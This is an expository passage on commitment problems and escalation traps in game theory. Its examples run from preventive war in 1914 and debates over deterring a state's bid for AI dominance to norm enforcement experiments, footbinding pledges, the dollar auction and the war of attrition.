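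Experiments can separate the two causes more cleanly. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) found that a commitment problem sharply increased fighting in the laboratory, while private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift. In 2011 the political scientist Tingley reported that bargaining broke down more often when players expected a longer future. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the prospect of future rounds supports cooperation. A longer future has the opposite effect here because a side that fights while it is strong locks in its share for longer. If the rising side's dominance in the worked example lasted three periods instead of one, the declining side would get 270 by fighting and at most 140 by waiting. These experiments show that people respond to the model's incentives, but not how often governments face them.

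*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) raises the theoretical objection that the standard account doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The worked example assumes that a war settles both periods, but real wars often end in a negotiated peace, which the parties must also keep. The paper therefore models war as a series of battles with chances to settle along the way. The objection leaves the explanation of how wars start largely intact, but the account is missing an important part if it doesn't explain why the peace holds.

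### Rulers who block reform

No higher authority enforces agreements between states, or between a ruler and the ruler's subjects. The economist Daron Acemoglu studied the second case in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). According to the original theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. If politics worked the same way, rulers would accept any reform that made the country richer, in return for a share of the gains. Acemoglu argued that they often refuse because nobody could enforce the bargain.

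Suppose a ruler takes 40 a year from an economy that produces 100. A reform would raise production to 150 but leave the ruler too weak to collect more than 10. The citizens could pay the ruler 50 a year and still keep 100 instead of 60. But after the reform, nothing would make them pay more than 10. If they paid in advance, the ruler could take the money and cancel the reform. The ruler could instead stay in power and promise not to seize the new wealth, but few people would trust that promise enough to invest. So the ruler blocks the reform, and the country stays poor.

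*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test of this argument in which groups did better when their members had more ways to commit. This was true even when only some players could commit, and even when they had to redistribute political power to do so. But only large improvements in the ability to commit had much effect, which suggests that a few modest guarantees may not win over a threatened elite.

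A faction that fears losing office can also take its country into a war that the country would do better to avoid. In Powell's model, with illustrative numbers, a country has a 60% chance of winning a war over resources worth 100, and the war would destroy a fifth of them. Fighting is worth 48 to the country and 32 to its rival, so both would gain from any settlement that gave the first country between 48 and 68. The governing faction keeps 80% of whatever its country gets, or 20% if it loses office. It has a 50% chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. War is therefore worth about 35.5 to the faction, while even a settlement of 68 is worth only 34. The opposition would be willing to promise the faction a larger share after a peaceful handover, but would have no reason to keep that promise once in office.

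### A government and its own later self

A government can face a commitment problem even when everyone in the country agrees on what is best. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose living there is worth 30 more to a group of families than living elsewhere, a flood would cost 80, and a dam costs 50. Once the houses exist, building the dam is the right decision, because it costs less than the flood. The families know this, so they build their houses there, and society spends 50 on a dam for a benefit of 30. If the government could bind itself never to build the dam, the families would stay away.

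Monetary policy has the same structure. In the model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. Once people have formed their expectations, a government that wants more jobs is tempted to raise inflation above them. People anticipate this, so the country gets higher inflation and no extra jobs. The problem arises because people act on their forecasts of what the government will do. Unlike the dieter in Schelling's example, the government has preferences that never change, and it takes the whole future into account. Kydland and Prescott therefore recommend fixed rules, such as a law against building on the flood plain. A government can pass such a law for its own citizens, but nobody can pass one for two rival states.

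### The case of 1914

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The First World War is the most studied of these, and some of its features closely match the worked example. German leaders believed that Russia's army would soon be too strong for them. Fearon argues that this mattered even if Russia never attacked, because a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, which German and Austrian leaders feared would break up Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have liked to promise moderation, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to give way despite any promise.

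Fearon doesn't claim that this was enough to cause the war. At the start of the July 1914 crisis, German leaders accepted a serious risk of war with Russia but seem to have hoped that it would let Austria punish Serbia. On this reading, fear of decline made German leaders more willing to gamble, and the gamble failed because governments hid how far they would go or misjudged how far others would. Striking first became a concern only late in the crisis, and even then there were political reasons to wait. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Russia to look like the aggressor so that Britain might stay out.

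Historians disagree about how much of this was fear. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted a war that would make their country dominant in Europe. Others think Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk on a limited war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility across several governments that misread one another. Historians also disagree about a meeting in December 1912 at which Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, called for war "the sooner the better". Some treat this as a decision for war, while others point out that little preparation followed.

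The dispute matters because leaders who want to expand have a strong incentive to claim they are acting before it is too late. The preventive motive is well documented in 1914, but the case doesn't show that a binding Russian promise would have kept the peace. If Fischer was right about German aims, the promise might have changed little.

### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

Some writers on AI expect a shift in power far larger and faster than Russia's. The blog post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that private information, and especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities). A state about to fall behind might reason like the declining side in the worked example, and no promise from the leader would reassure it.

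One proposal is to make attempts at dominance pointless. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first perhaps with covert cyberattacks and ultimately with strikes on data centers. They thought the leading AI powers were already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make the arrangement more stable, they recommended that states build large data centers away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

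In the worked example, suppose the declining side could pay 5 to sabotage its rival's growth and keep its own chance of winning at 0.7. It could then secure at least 125, because it could still go to war, while waiting is worth at most 120. In Schelling's terms, announcing the sabotage would be a warning rather than a threat, since the declining side would want to carry it out anyway. A rival that understood this would have little reason to begin the project, and both sides would avoid the much greater cost of war.

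Critics question whether real states could meet the conditions. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that this kind of deterrence has an observability problem, because states may miss a decisive advance, or mistake ordinary research for one and attack without cause. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. Here a state threatens to strike before it has been harmed, based on a forecast about a rival's software. If it isn't sure it would recognize the last safe moment to act, it has a reason to strike early.

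Sabotage that brings the attacker little loss also has a drawback. Under Powell's condition, the less a state loses by striking, the smaller the shift in power that can justify a strike. Rivals might therefore come to sabotage ordinary AI projects as well as bids for dominance. A state that expected sabotage whatever it did would gain nothing by holding back, and would do better to hide its data centers and build faster.

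### Promising not to exploit a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure its rivals instead. They ask what would happen if AI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely by every means of power. They aren't sure this is possible, since the leader would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level. But rivals might fear it enough to attack first. Patell and Guest define restraint as the United States not threatening other countries' survival even if it could.

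The leader in the race to build advanced AI faces two obstacles to making a credible promise. It will be far more powerful when the time comes to keep its word, so penalties that seem large today may seem trivial then. It may also want different things by then, because governments change and power can change the people who hold it.

Many familiar ways of showing good faith fail for the first reason. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by exploiting its lead and lose 30 in reputation by breaking a public promise. It would make the promise, wait, and break it for a net gain of 70. The loss may even be smaller than 30, because American voters might not punish a broken promise to a foreign adversary, and other states might no longer be able to. Spending 30 now on a gesture of good faith would be even less convincing. An aggressive government would spend the money just as readily as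 a restrained one, since it has more to gain from avoiding an early attack, and the spending would not affect whether it later exploited its lead.

Patell and Guest therefore turn to unusual commitment devices. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The arrangement would be useful even if the chips were never returned, so the deposit could last indefinitely. But nobody knows how large it would have to be, and a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back. Another device is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. A third is a switch that automatically disables vital American systems if the United States strikes first. The switch resembles the automatic retaliation Schelling described, except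 that it punishes the state that installs it. A false alarm could be just as disastrous.

The strongest promise would be to build AI systems that can't or won't help destroy another country. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee this. Rivals would also have to verify that no secret data center was running a different system, that nobody had retrained the approved system, and that the approved system wouldn't help build a less restrained successor. Even an AI system that refused all military work might make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons.

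Patell and Guest also list measures the government could begin now. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. They concede that each measure is weak alone and that some could backfire. For instance, a rival might conclude from new rules for AI-designed weapons that such weapons were coming.

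Their case for trying anyway rests on uncertainty. The declining side in the worked example knows exactly what is coming, but a real rival would not. Suppose the rival would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from being exploited by the leader, so that it attacks only if it thinks exploitation is more than 20% likely. It believes there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would then get one first, and an 80% chance that the United States would exploit that advantage. The product is 24%, so the rival attacks. If a package of modest measures cut the last figure to 50%, the product would fall to 15%, and the rival would wait. The reassurance might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

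This would be fragile. By the same arithmetic, an intelligence report that raised the first figure from 50% to 70% would bring the total back up to 21%, even with the measures still in place.

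## How groups hold their own members to a harmful course

A government or firm that stays on a bad course is often divided about it. The people who would have to change direction first may lose by doing so, even if the group as a whole would gain.

### Leaders who pay for backing down

Schelling's union officials stirred up their own members so that the officials could not accept a low wage. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) builds a similar idea into a model of international crises. An audience cost is the penalty a leader faces at home for backing down in public. In the model, two leaders confront each other, and each chooses at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. The audience cost grows as the confrontation continues.

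Suppose each leader would lose 6 points in a war, and a leader who backs down loses 1 point for every week the crisis has lasted. In the first week both would rather concede than fight, but each holds out in the hope that the other will concede first. From the seventh week, backing down is worse than war, so they fight, although either would have done better by conceding at the start. The voters may lose as well, because they made their leader afraid to back down and the war hurts them too.

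The same penalty for backing down can also prevent wars. A leader who is only bluffing will give way before the penalty grows too large, so one who holds out is probably willing to fight, and the other side can settle once it knows this. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz described imaginary crises to Americans and found that they disapproved of presidents who made threats and then backed down. But as Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* points out, Tomz found stronger disapproval when the president backed down after fighting had begun, but no evidence that a display of force before then increased it. If so, leaders can't make backing down more damaging to themselves step by step during a crisis,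 though the model assumes they can.

Evidence from real crises is harder to interpret. Political scientists who examined crises since 1945 found hardly any clear examples of audience costs having an effect. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would leave them no way out, and voters cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had been consistent. The costs could still be large, since leaders who feared them would try not to incur them.

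Voters may also punish leaders for breaking a promise to intervene in a war but not for breaking a promise to stay out. A 2015 experiment suggested that they punish both, but *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment and found a penalty only for the first. If that is right, a public promise to fight binds a leader more than a public promise of restraint, and voters make it easier for a leader to enter a war than to avoid one.

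### Factions that trade support

A group can also take on too much because its factions trade support for each other's projects. Political scientists call this logrolling.

Suppose three factions each have two favourite projects. Each project is worth 7 to the faction that wants it and costs every faction 3. Any project voted on alone would lose two to one. But if two factions agree to back one of each other's projects, both gain 7 − 6 = 1, while the third loses 6. If all three pairs of factions make such a deal, all six projects pass. Each faction then gets 14 and pays 18, which leaves it 4 worse off than with no deals. A faction that pulled out of one of its deals alone would lose another 1. William Riker and Steven Brams described this paradox of vote trading in 1973.

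In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder used logrolling to explain why great powers expand until they have more enemies than they can handle. His clearest case is Germany before 1914. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. The navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. The army wanted a plan for a quick attack on France. Each group got what it cared about most and accepted the others' demands in return, and the resulting foreign policy set Germany against three great powers.

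Snyder added that such coalitions have to justify their policies to the public, so they claim that conquest pays for itself or that rivals will back down if threatened. Some leaders come to believe these claims, and others find that their supporters do, which makes retreat harder. He expected the problem to be worst where a few narrow interests share power, and milder in democracies or under a single strong leadership, where someone is accountable for the overall harm.

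Snyder's evidence comes from five great powers and depends on judging which of their expansions were excessive. In a 1992 review, Fareed Zakaria objected that Snyder assumed the international system rewards only moderation, and so saw any bolder policy as a failure of domestic politics. The vote-trading example avoids this objection because its losses are given, whereas German leaders in 1914 disagreed about how much danger their policies were creating.

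### Punishment can hold up almost any norm

Leaders and factions gain something from these arrangements, but ordinary members can also keep up a practice that benefits nobody if they punish anyone who gives it up.

In their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued on theoretical grounds that punishment can sustain any behavior in a group, even a harmful one. Suppose each person in a village of ten performs a ritual that costs them $5 and does no good. If someone skips it, each of the other nine fines them $1. Skipping saves $5 but brings $9 in fines, so everyone performs the ritual. The villagers impose the fines because they treat anyone who doesn't as another offender. As long as everyone complies, they rarely have to punish anyone, so the system costs them little more than the ritual itself.

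The difficulty is that someone has to punish the villagers who don't punish, someone else has to punish those who let them off, and so on forever. Boyd later came to think this chain unrealistic. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) compared it to a mathematical trick and offered another explanation, in which people tend to copy whatever most others do as well as whatever brings the best results.

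A tendency to copy the majority could sustain a practice that goes against each person's self-interest, even without punishment, but only if it had more than half the weight in people's decisions. Henrich and Boyd consider this implausible, because new and better practices could then never spread. A much weaker tendency can sustain punishment, since people have to punish only when somebody slips. If people slip 1% of the time, and punishment hurts the person punished three times as much as the punisher, the tendency needs a weight of only about a third of 1%. Once punishment is common, self-interest is enough to keep people complying.

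Henrich and Boyd wrote their model to explain cooperation, but the benefit to the group cancels out when a member compares complying with defecting, so the same calculation would sustain a useless practice. Competition between groups might favour useful norms, since Henrich and Boyd argue that cooperation can spread from groups that have it to those that don't. A group with few competitors could keep a bad norm for a very long time.

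Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues tested this with 232 students in Melbourne (*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, 2017). They lowered the return on contributions in the public goods game so that contributing no longer helped the group. In the harmful version, each of the four players in a group got back 0.2 coins for every coin in the pot, so the group lost a fifth of whatever it put in. In a neutral version, each got back 0.25 and the group broke even. In each of twenty rounds, players received 30 coins and could contribute up to 20. In half the groups, players could then pay 1 coin to make another player lose 3.

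| Average contribution per round | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral pot** | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| **Harmful pot** | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Nearly three quarters of the players who could punish did so at least once, mostly against people who had contributed less than average. They were probably not taking revenge, because players could not tell who had punished them. In the harmful version, the additional contributions cost each player 10.8 coins over the whole game. The punishments wasted more, an average of 39 coins per player, because the average group handed out 39 penalties in the first nineteen rounds and each penalty destroyed 4 coins. A few very punitive groups pull this average up, since half the groups handed out 12 or fewer penalties.

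Abbink and colleagues then showed the instructions to another 115 students and paid them for guessing how most others would judge each contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, even though it was best for everyone. Students who watched a game with more punishment judged zero contributions more harshly, which suggests that punishment strengthens the norm as well as enforcing it.

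These effects were modest, since even with punishment players put in only 3.4 of a possible 20 coins. Contributing to the harmful pot is also partly generous, because each coin gives the other three players 0.6 between them. The students may have applied a rule that works well elsewhere without noticing that it did harm here. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will punish to defend a familiar norm that has stopped being useful, but weaker evidence for Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can sustain "anything else".

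### Enforcing a norm that nobody believes in

The students in Melbourne apparently approved of the norm they enforced, but people sometimes enforce norms they privately reject. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) called this the emperor's dilemma, after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes". Members who conform only to fit in worry that others will notice. They can look sincere by criticising someone who doesn't conform, but this also increases the pressure on everyone else. In the paper's computer model, a very small number of true believers could cause enforcement to spread through a population that didn't share their beliefs.

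Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, looked for this behaviour at a wine tasting. Fifty-two students each tried three wines. The first two came from the same bottle, and the third was the same wine with vinegar in it. Before grading the wines themselves, the students saw the grades of four other tasters, all simulated by computer, who praised the first wine and graded the second even lower than the vinegar. A fifth simulated taster then correctly gave the first two the same grade. Just over half of the students followed the majority and graded the second wine below the first.

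The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Even those who had gone along with the majority rated the lone dissenter above the others when the grades were secret, but they rated the dissenter lower when the grades were public. Students who had not conformed preferred the dissenter in both cases.

A second experiment used a passage of deliberate nonsense by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. Students who graded it privately gave it 1.56 out of 4 on average. Those who graded it publicly, after four others had praised it, gave it 2.73. As in the first experiment, students who had praised the passage marked down a lone critic more in public than in private.

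In a pilot version of the wine tasting, the simulated tasters praised the vinegar, but the students refused to agree. Willer and colleagues suspect that mild social pressure sways people only if they are somewhat unsure of their own judgment. In a real group, the pressure may be much stronger, because a dissenter could lose a job or all their friends.

False enforcement would also be pointless if everyone recognised it, but in a third experiment Willer and colleagues found that people took enforcers to be sincere. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, reply that audiences often suspect an ulterior motive. They distinguish people who are asked for their opinion of a deviant from people who intervene unasked. The wine tasters had been asked, so their example may not apply to people who volunteer to enforce a norm.

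Such a norm collapses more easily when people don't enforce it. If everyone merely assumes that the others believe in it, one honest remark or a secret ballot could end it, as the child's remark does in Andersen's story. If people also punish dissent, anyone who speaks up gets into trouble and the others learn to keep quiet.

### Sacrifice as a test of loyalty

Some groups demand sacrifices of their members from the beginning, such as wearing strange clothes, restricting their diet or giving up outside friends. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that these demands can benefit the members by keeping out free riders, even if the demands have no value in themselves.

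Suppose belonging to a commune is worth 10 to a devoted member if all the others are devoted, but only 5 if half of them are freeloaders. A freeloader gets at most 4 from belonging. If the commune makes everyone give up something worth 4.5, the freeloaders stay away and the devoted members are left with 5.5, more than the 5 they had before. The demand can also make members put more effort into the group by making activities outside it less rewarding. For example, members who must dress in a way that puts off strangers have fewer opportunities elsewhere.

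The anthropologists Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) studied 83 American communes, most of them from the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but this was not true of secular ones. Sacrifice may therefore help a commune last only when members share a belief that gives the sacrifice meaning. The causation could also run the other way, if communes that were already close-knit found it easier to make demands. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* similarly suggests that following milder customs, such as giving holiday gifts, may build trust that helps people in later dealings, even though economists consider these customs wasteful.

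None of this is harmful while the group is doing something worthwhile, but it becomes dangerous if the group changes course for the worse. Half-hearted people, who would have been the first to object or leave, never joined. Those who did join have given up the jobs and friendships they would need outside. The members have created a closed-exit lock-in themselves, for a good reason. A member who would have left a freely chosen club after a loss of 1 might now put up with a loss of 10.

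### Persisting in order to have been right

Decision makers can also hold themselves to a course through escalation of commitment, which means putting in more money or effort because of what they have already put in, despite signs that the course is failing. This can happen without a rival, though it may also happen in a bidding contest, where each rival's bids push the other to continue.

In a classic experiment, published in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's finance executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive extra research money, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All then saw how the chosen division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice themselves and saw it fail gave that division about $13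 million. The other groups gave the division chosen earlier between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

Students who had inherited the decision saw the same figures but gave the struggling division less. Its need for money, which can be a good reason to support it, therefore can't explain the difference. Staw's explanation was that people want to justify their earlier choices, to themselves as well as to others.

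Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, which combined many such studies, found that people responsible for the original decision did persist more on average. Their motive is harder to establish. A manager may keep a project going because they can't admit a mistake, or because they will lose their job if it closes. The firm is harmed either way, but the remedy differs. A manager who fears dismissal may need a job guarantee, whereas one who can't admit a mistake may need to hand the decision to somebody else.

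Glen Whyte reported in 1993 that groups escalated more often than individuals, although committees might be expected to correct such errors because some members will not have backed the original choice. Esade's *What game theory can tell us about group decision-making* describes a more recent model by Ignacio Duran, Alejandro Montecinos-Pearce and Pablo Rodrigo, in which a committee votes repeatedly on whether to continue. Its members receive private information and send one another messages. Most of them have the organisation's interests at heart, but some don't. If the loyal majority is so small that each loyal member can affect the result, a committee that has begun to escalate never stops.

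The model also supports bringing in outsiders, who have no past decision to defend and are more willing to say that a project is failing. This fits Staw's result, in which the students who inherited the choice were less attached to it. But an outside adviser who depends on the committee for the next contract may be no freer to speak than its members.

### Whether groups compete harder than individuals

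Groups might also treat each other worse than individuals do. The psychologist Tim Wildschut and colleagues examined this in a 2003 meta-analysis, *Beyond the Group Mind*, which combined 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games.

Groups were more competitive than individuals by an average of 0.77 standard deviations, a large effect for social psychology. Roughly, a typical group competed harder than 78% of individuals. The gap was wider when group members had to reach a joint decision, when the two sides could talk freely and when their interests conflicted sharply. Wildschut and colleagues attribute the gap to greed, because members can encourage one another to take advantage of the other side, and to fear, because people expect a group to be less trustworthy than a person.

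Much of this evidence came from one circle of researchers, who mostly studied students in brief encounters. Economists have since found more varied results. Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality*, list one study of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which groups cooperated more than individuals, another with random errors that found no difference, and a trust game in which groups cooperated less.

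Their own experiment combined a three-player Stag Hunt with a contest for power. If all three players cooperated, they shared the gains according to the power each had won. Groups cooperated less than individuals when past power gave no advantage in the next contest. When past power did give an advantage, cooperation broke down for both groups and individuals, and the difference between them disappeared. One possible reason for the mixed results is that groups tend to reason more strategically, which favours defection in a single encounter but can favour cooperation if the players will meet again.

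### How families gave up footbinding

Group members who hold one another to a bad practice can sometimes use commitment to get out of it. The best-known example is the end of footbinding in China. For centuries, families crippled their young daughters by binding their feet. In Dingxian, a county south of Beijing, 99% of girls had bound feet in 1889 and 94% in 1899. By 1919 the practice had ended there.

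In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that families bound their daughters' feet because they thought nobody would marry the girls otherwise. A family could hate the custom and still follow it, since stopping alone would ruin its daughter's chances of marriage. This is a Stag Hunt, so a family that wanted to stop needed to trust that enough others would stop too.

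Reformers campaigned against footbinding and told people that the rest of the world did without it. They also founded associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was essential because it guaranteed that the daughters would have husbands. An association needed only enough families to marry among themselves, not a whole province, and once it had them, others could join at little risk.

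Such a pledge had the features that Schelling looked for in a commitment. It was public, and it soon became hard to reverse, because parents had to start binding a daughter's feet while her bones were still soft. After a family had kept the pledge for several years, it could no longer bind her feet.

Later research has cast doubt on the role of marriage. Melissa Brown, Laurel Bossen and colleagues (2012) studied more than 7,000 rural women and found that most of those with bound feet had not married into richer families. This doesn't refute Mackie outright, because under a universal custom binding would bring no advantage, only protection from not marrying at all. But Bossen and Hill Gates argued in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) that families bound young girls' feet to keep them sitting at spinning and other handwork that earned money. When factory-made cloth destroyed the value of that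 work, families had less reason to bind. If they are right, the custom would have declined even without pledges. Governments also banned footbinding in these years, and some officials inspected homes and imposed fines, so the effect of the pledges is hard to separate from that of the other changes.

Mackie predicted that the same method would help end female genital cutting, which he thought was the same type of convention. If so, either nearly all the families in a community should cut their daughters or almost none should. Charles Efferson and colleagues (2015) studied communities in Sudan and found that in many of them, families who cut lived alongside families who did not. A pledge by neighbours may change little for families who cut because of their own beliefs, or who differ in how much they care about what others do. Pledges help most where people already want to stop and are only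 waiting for one another.

### Leaders who had to keep helping

*Stand by Me* (Brandts, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that gives cleaner evidence that commitment can free a group. Students at the University of Valencia worked in imaginary firms of four. In each round they chose how hard to work, from 0 to 40 hours, and everyone's bonus depended on the fewest hours anyone in the firm had worked. Each hour cost the firm's one skilled worker 1 and each of the other three 9.

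For the first ten rounds the bonus was so low that the three did best by doing nothing, and by the tenth round every firm's output was zero. The researchers then raised the bonus. If all four worked 40 hours, the less skilled would get 400 each instead of 200. But one who worked 40 hours while somebody else did nothing would end up with −160, so working 40 hours was worthwhile only if the chance that all the others would do the same was above 64%. Few people would be that confident after ten rounds that ended with zero output.

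In some firms, the skilled worker could help the other three. Each unit of help lowered each of their hourly costs by 1 and raised the helper's by 3. With two units of help, all four workers had an hourly cost of 7, and the less skilled workers needed only a 50% chance that the others would join in for it to be worth doing so themselves.

When helpers could change the amount every round, the firms did slightly worse than those with no help. Helpers gave something in 70% of rounds, but they typically changed the amount six times in twenty rounds and tended to cut it just as things were improving. Their colleagues reacted badly, and a cut did almost three times as much damage as an increase did good.

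Brandts and colleagues then made helpers fix the amount for ten rounds at a time. Effort rose well above its level in the other two versions. The table shows average earnings per round over the last ten rounds.

| | Skilled worker | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| **No help possible** | 476 | 288 |
| **Help changeable every round** | 377 | 302 |
| **Help fixed for ten rounds** | 467 | 377 |

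The amount of help was only slightly higher than before, so its steadiness seems to have made the difference. Steady help gave the group time to settle into working hard, after which it no longer needed the help. Four firms that had reached full effort by round 20 then had their help cut, and all four worked at full effort from round 22 to the end. The researchers' statistical model suggests that helpers who were free to choose had believed too early that their colleagues had learned to trust one another.

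The researchers imposed the commitment in this experiment, but a real leader would have to accept it voluntarily. The skilled worker had little reason to, earning about as much with fixed help as when help was impossible. The other three gained 267 a round between them and could easily have paid the skilled worker to commit, but the rules included no way to do so.

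## Contests and races that no competitor can leave alone

Members of a group can ruin one another even if nobody has made a commitment and nobody punishes those who leave. When rivals compete for a single prize and can't recover what they spend, each may prefer at every step to continue, until together they have spent more than the prize is worth.

### The dollar auction

The economist Martin Shubik described a simple example in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. If bids rise in steps of five cents, the trailing bidder is always five cents behind and must add ten cents to take the lead.

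| Standing bids | Trailing bidder stops | Trailing bidder raises and wins |
|---|---|---|
| **$0.25 and $0.20** | −$0.20 | +$0.70 |
| **$0.50 and $0.45** | −$0.45 | +$0.45 |
| **$1.00 and $0.95** | −$0.95 | −$0.05 |
| **$2.00 and $1.95** | −$1.95 | −$1.05 |

However high the bids are, a trailing bidder who raises and wins ends up 90 cents better off than one who stops. In *Social Traps* (1973), the systems theorist John Platt identified two "moments of truth" in the game. The first bid above fifty cents guarantees the auctioneer a profit, and the first bid above a dollar guarantees that even the winner loses money. But neither moment changes the trailing bidder's choice, which is whether to risk another ten cents for a dollar. *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps* (Costanza, 1984) points out that this looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks the next bid has more than a 10%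 chance of winning.

Shubik and his colleagues liked to play the game at parties. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes his report that the auctioneer quite often took between three and five dollars in total. The psychologist Allan Teger later ran many such auctions in laboratories and classrooms. According to Costanza, undergraduates, graduates and faculty all played much the same way, and those who bid more than a dollar included department chairmen and experts on game theory. Most joined to win money, but as the bids neared a dollar, they began to talk about saving face, getting their money back or punishing the other bidder. Each tended to think the other must be crazy to continue, without noticing that they were both in the same position.

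The most extreme results come from classrooms, where J. Keith Murnighan once sold a $20 bill for $54 and reported another sale at $2,000. Teachers are more likely to write up auctions like these than ones where bidding stopped early. *The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2016) reports a more controlled test, in which people in Bari bid for a prize worth one euro, alone or in teams of two, against the same opponent ten times. They bid far more than is optimal in theory, though teams bid less than individuals and escalation declined with experience. The result for teams is tentative because each condition had only eight pairs of opponents.

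### What rational bidders would do

Rational players can avoid the trap. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out how they should bid if both have exactly $2.50 and know it. A bidder at $1.55 would gain by jumping to $2.50, because the extra 95 cents would win the dollar for certain. A rival who understands this won't challenge a bid of $1.55. By the same reasoning, a bidder at 60 cents would gain by jumping to $1.55, so the first player should open at 60 cents and the other should not bid. O'Neill concluded that the auction is "not innately a trap" and works by exploiting irrationality.

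That solution depends on a known limit to what each side can spend. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) removes the limit and shows that bidders can rationally escalate, but that no equilibrium earns the auctioneer more than a dollar on average. In the most wasteful equilibria, with five-cent steps, the trailing bidder raises 90% of the time, however much both have already spent. Each raise costs ten cents and has a 10% chance of winning the dollar, so the trailing bidder breaks even on average by raising. The auctioneer takes in more than a dollar in 37% of such auctions and at least three dollars in about 4%.

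A single expensive auction is therefore poor evidence that any bidder was foolish. But Shubik often saw auctions raise sums that should be rare among sensible bidders, so pride or miscalculation probably played a part. In some equilibria, the bidding stops at five cents, and Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that people may escalate because they can't coordinate on one of these.

Losing money also teaches people to stay away. On penny auction websites, customers paid a fee for every bid, usually 75 cents, and the last bidder won the product. One site collected $4,937.72 for an iPad whose winner paid $117.47. Wang and Xu (2013), in *Selling a Dollar for More Than a Dollar?*, studied all 22 million bids placed on that site. The overwhelming majority of new bidders lost some money and left for good within about a week, while a few skilled players made substantial profits. Such a site needs a constant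 supply of newcomers, and this one closed after less than two years.

### The war of attrition

Many theorists treat the dollar auction as a war of attrition, a contest in which each rival's losses grow until it leaves, and the last to leave takes the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith analysed the war of attrition in the 1970s to explain why animals display at each other until one gives up. Two firms that are losing money in a market with room for only one face the same choice between leaving and holding on in the hope that the other leaves first.

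Suppose the prize is worth V to each side and staying costs each of them 1 per unit of time. If the other side quits at rate λ, then staying for a short time dt costs dt and has a probability λ·dt of winning V. A player is willing to choose at random between staying and quitting only if the two balance:

λV = 1, so λ = 1/V

The contest ends when either side quits, which happens at rate 2/V, so it lasts V/2 on average. Both sides pay until then, so on average each spends V/2 and together they spend V, the value of the whole prize. Each side's even chance of winning is also worth V/2, so on average neither gains anything.

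For example, if the prize is worth 100 and each day costs each side 1, each side has about a 1% chance of quitting on any day. The contest lasts 50 days on average. The chance that it lasts longer than t days is e^(−2t/100), so in 14% of cases it lasts more than 100 days and even the winner ends up with a net loss.

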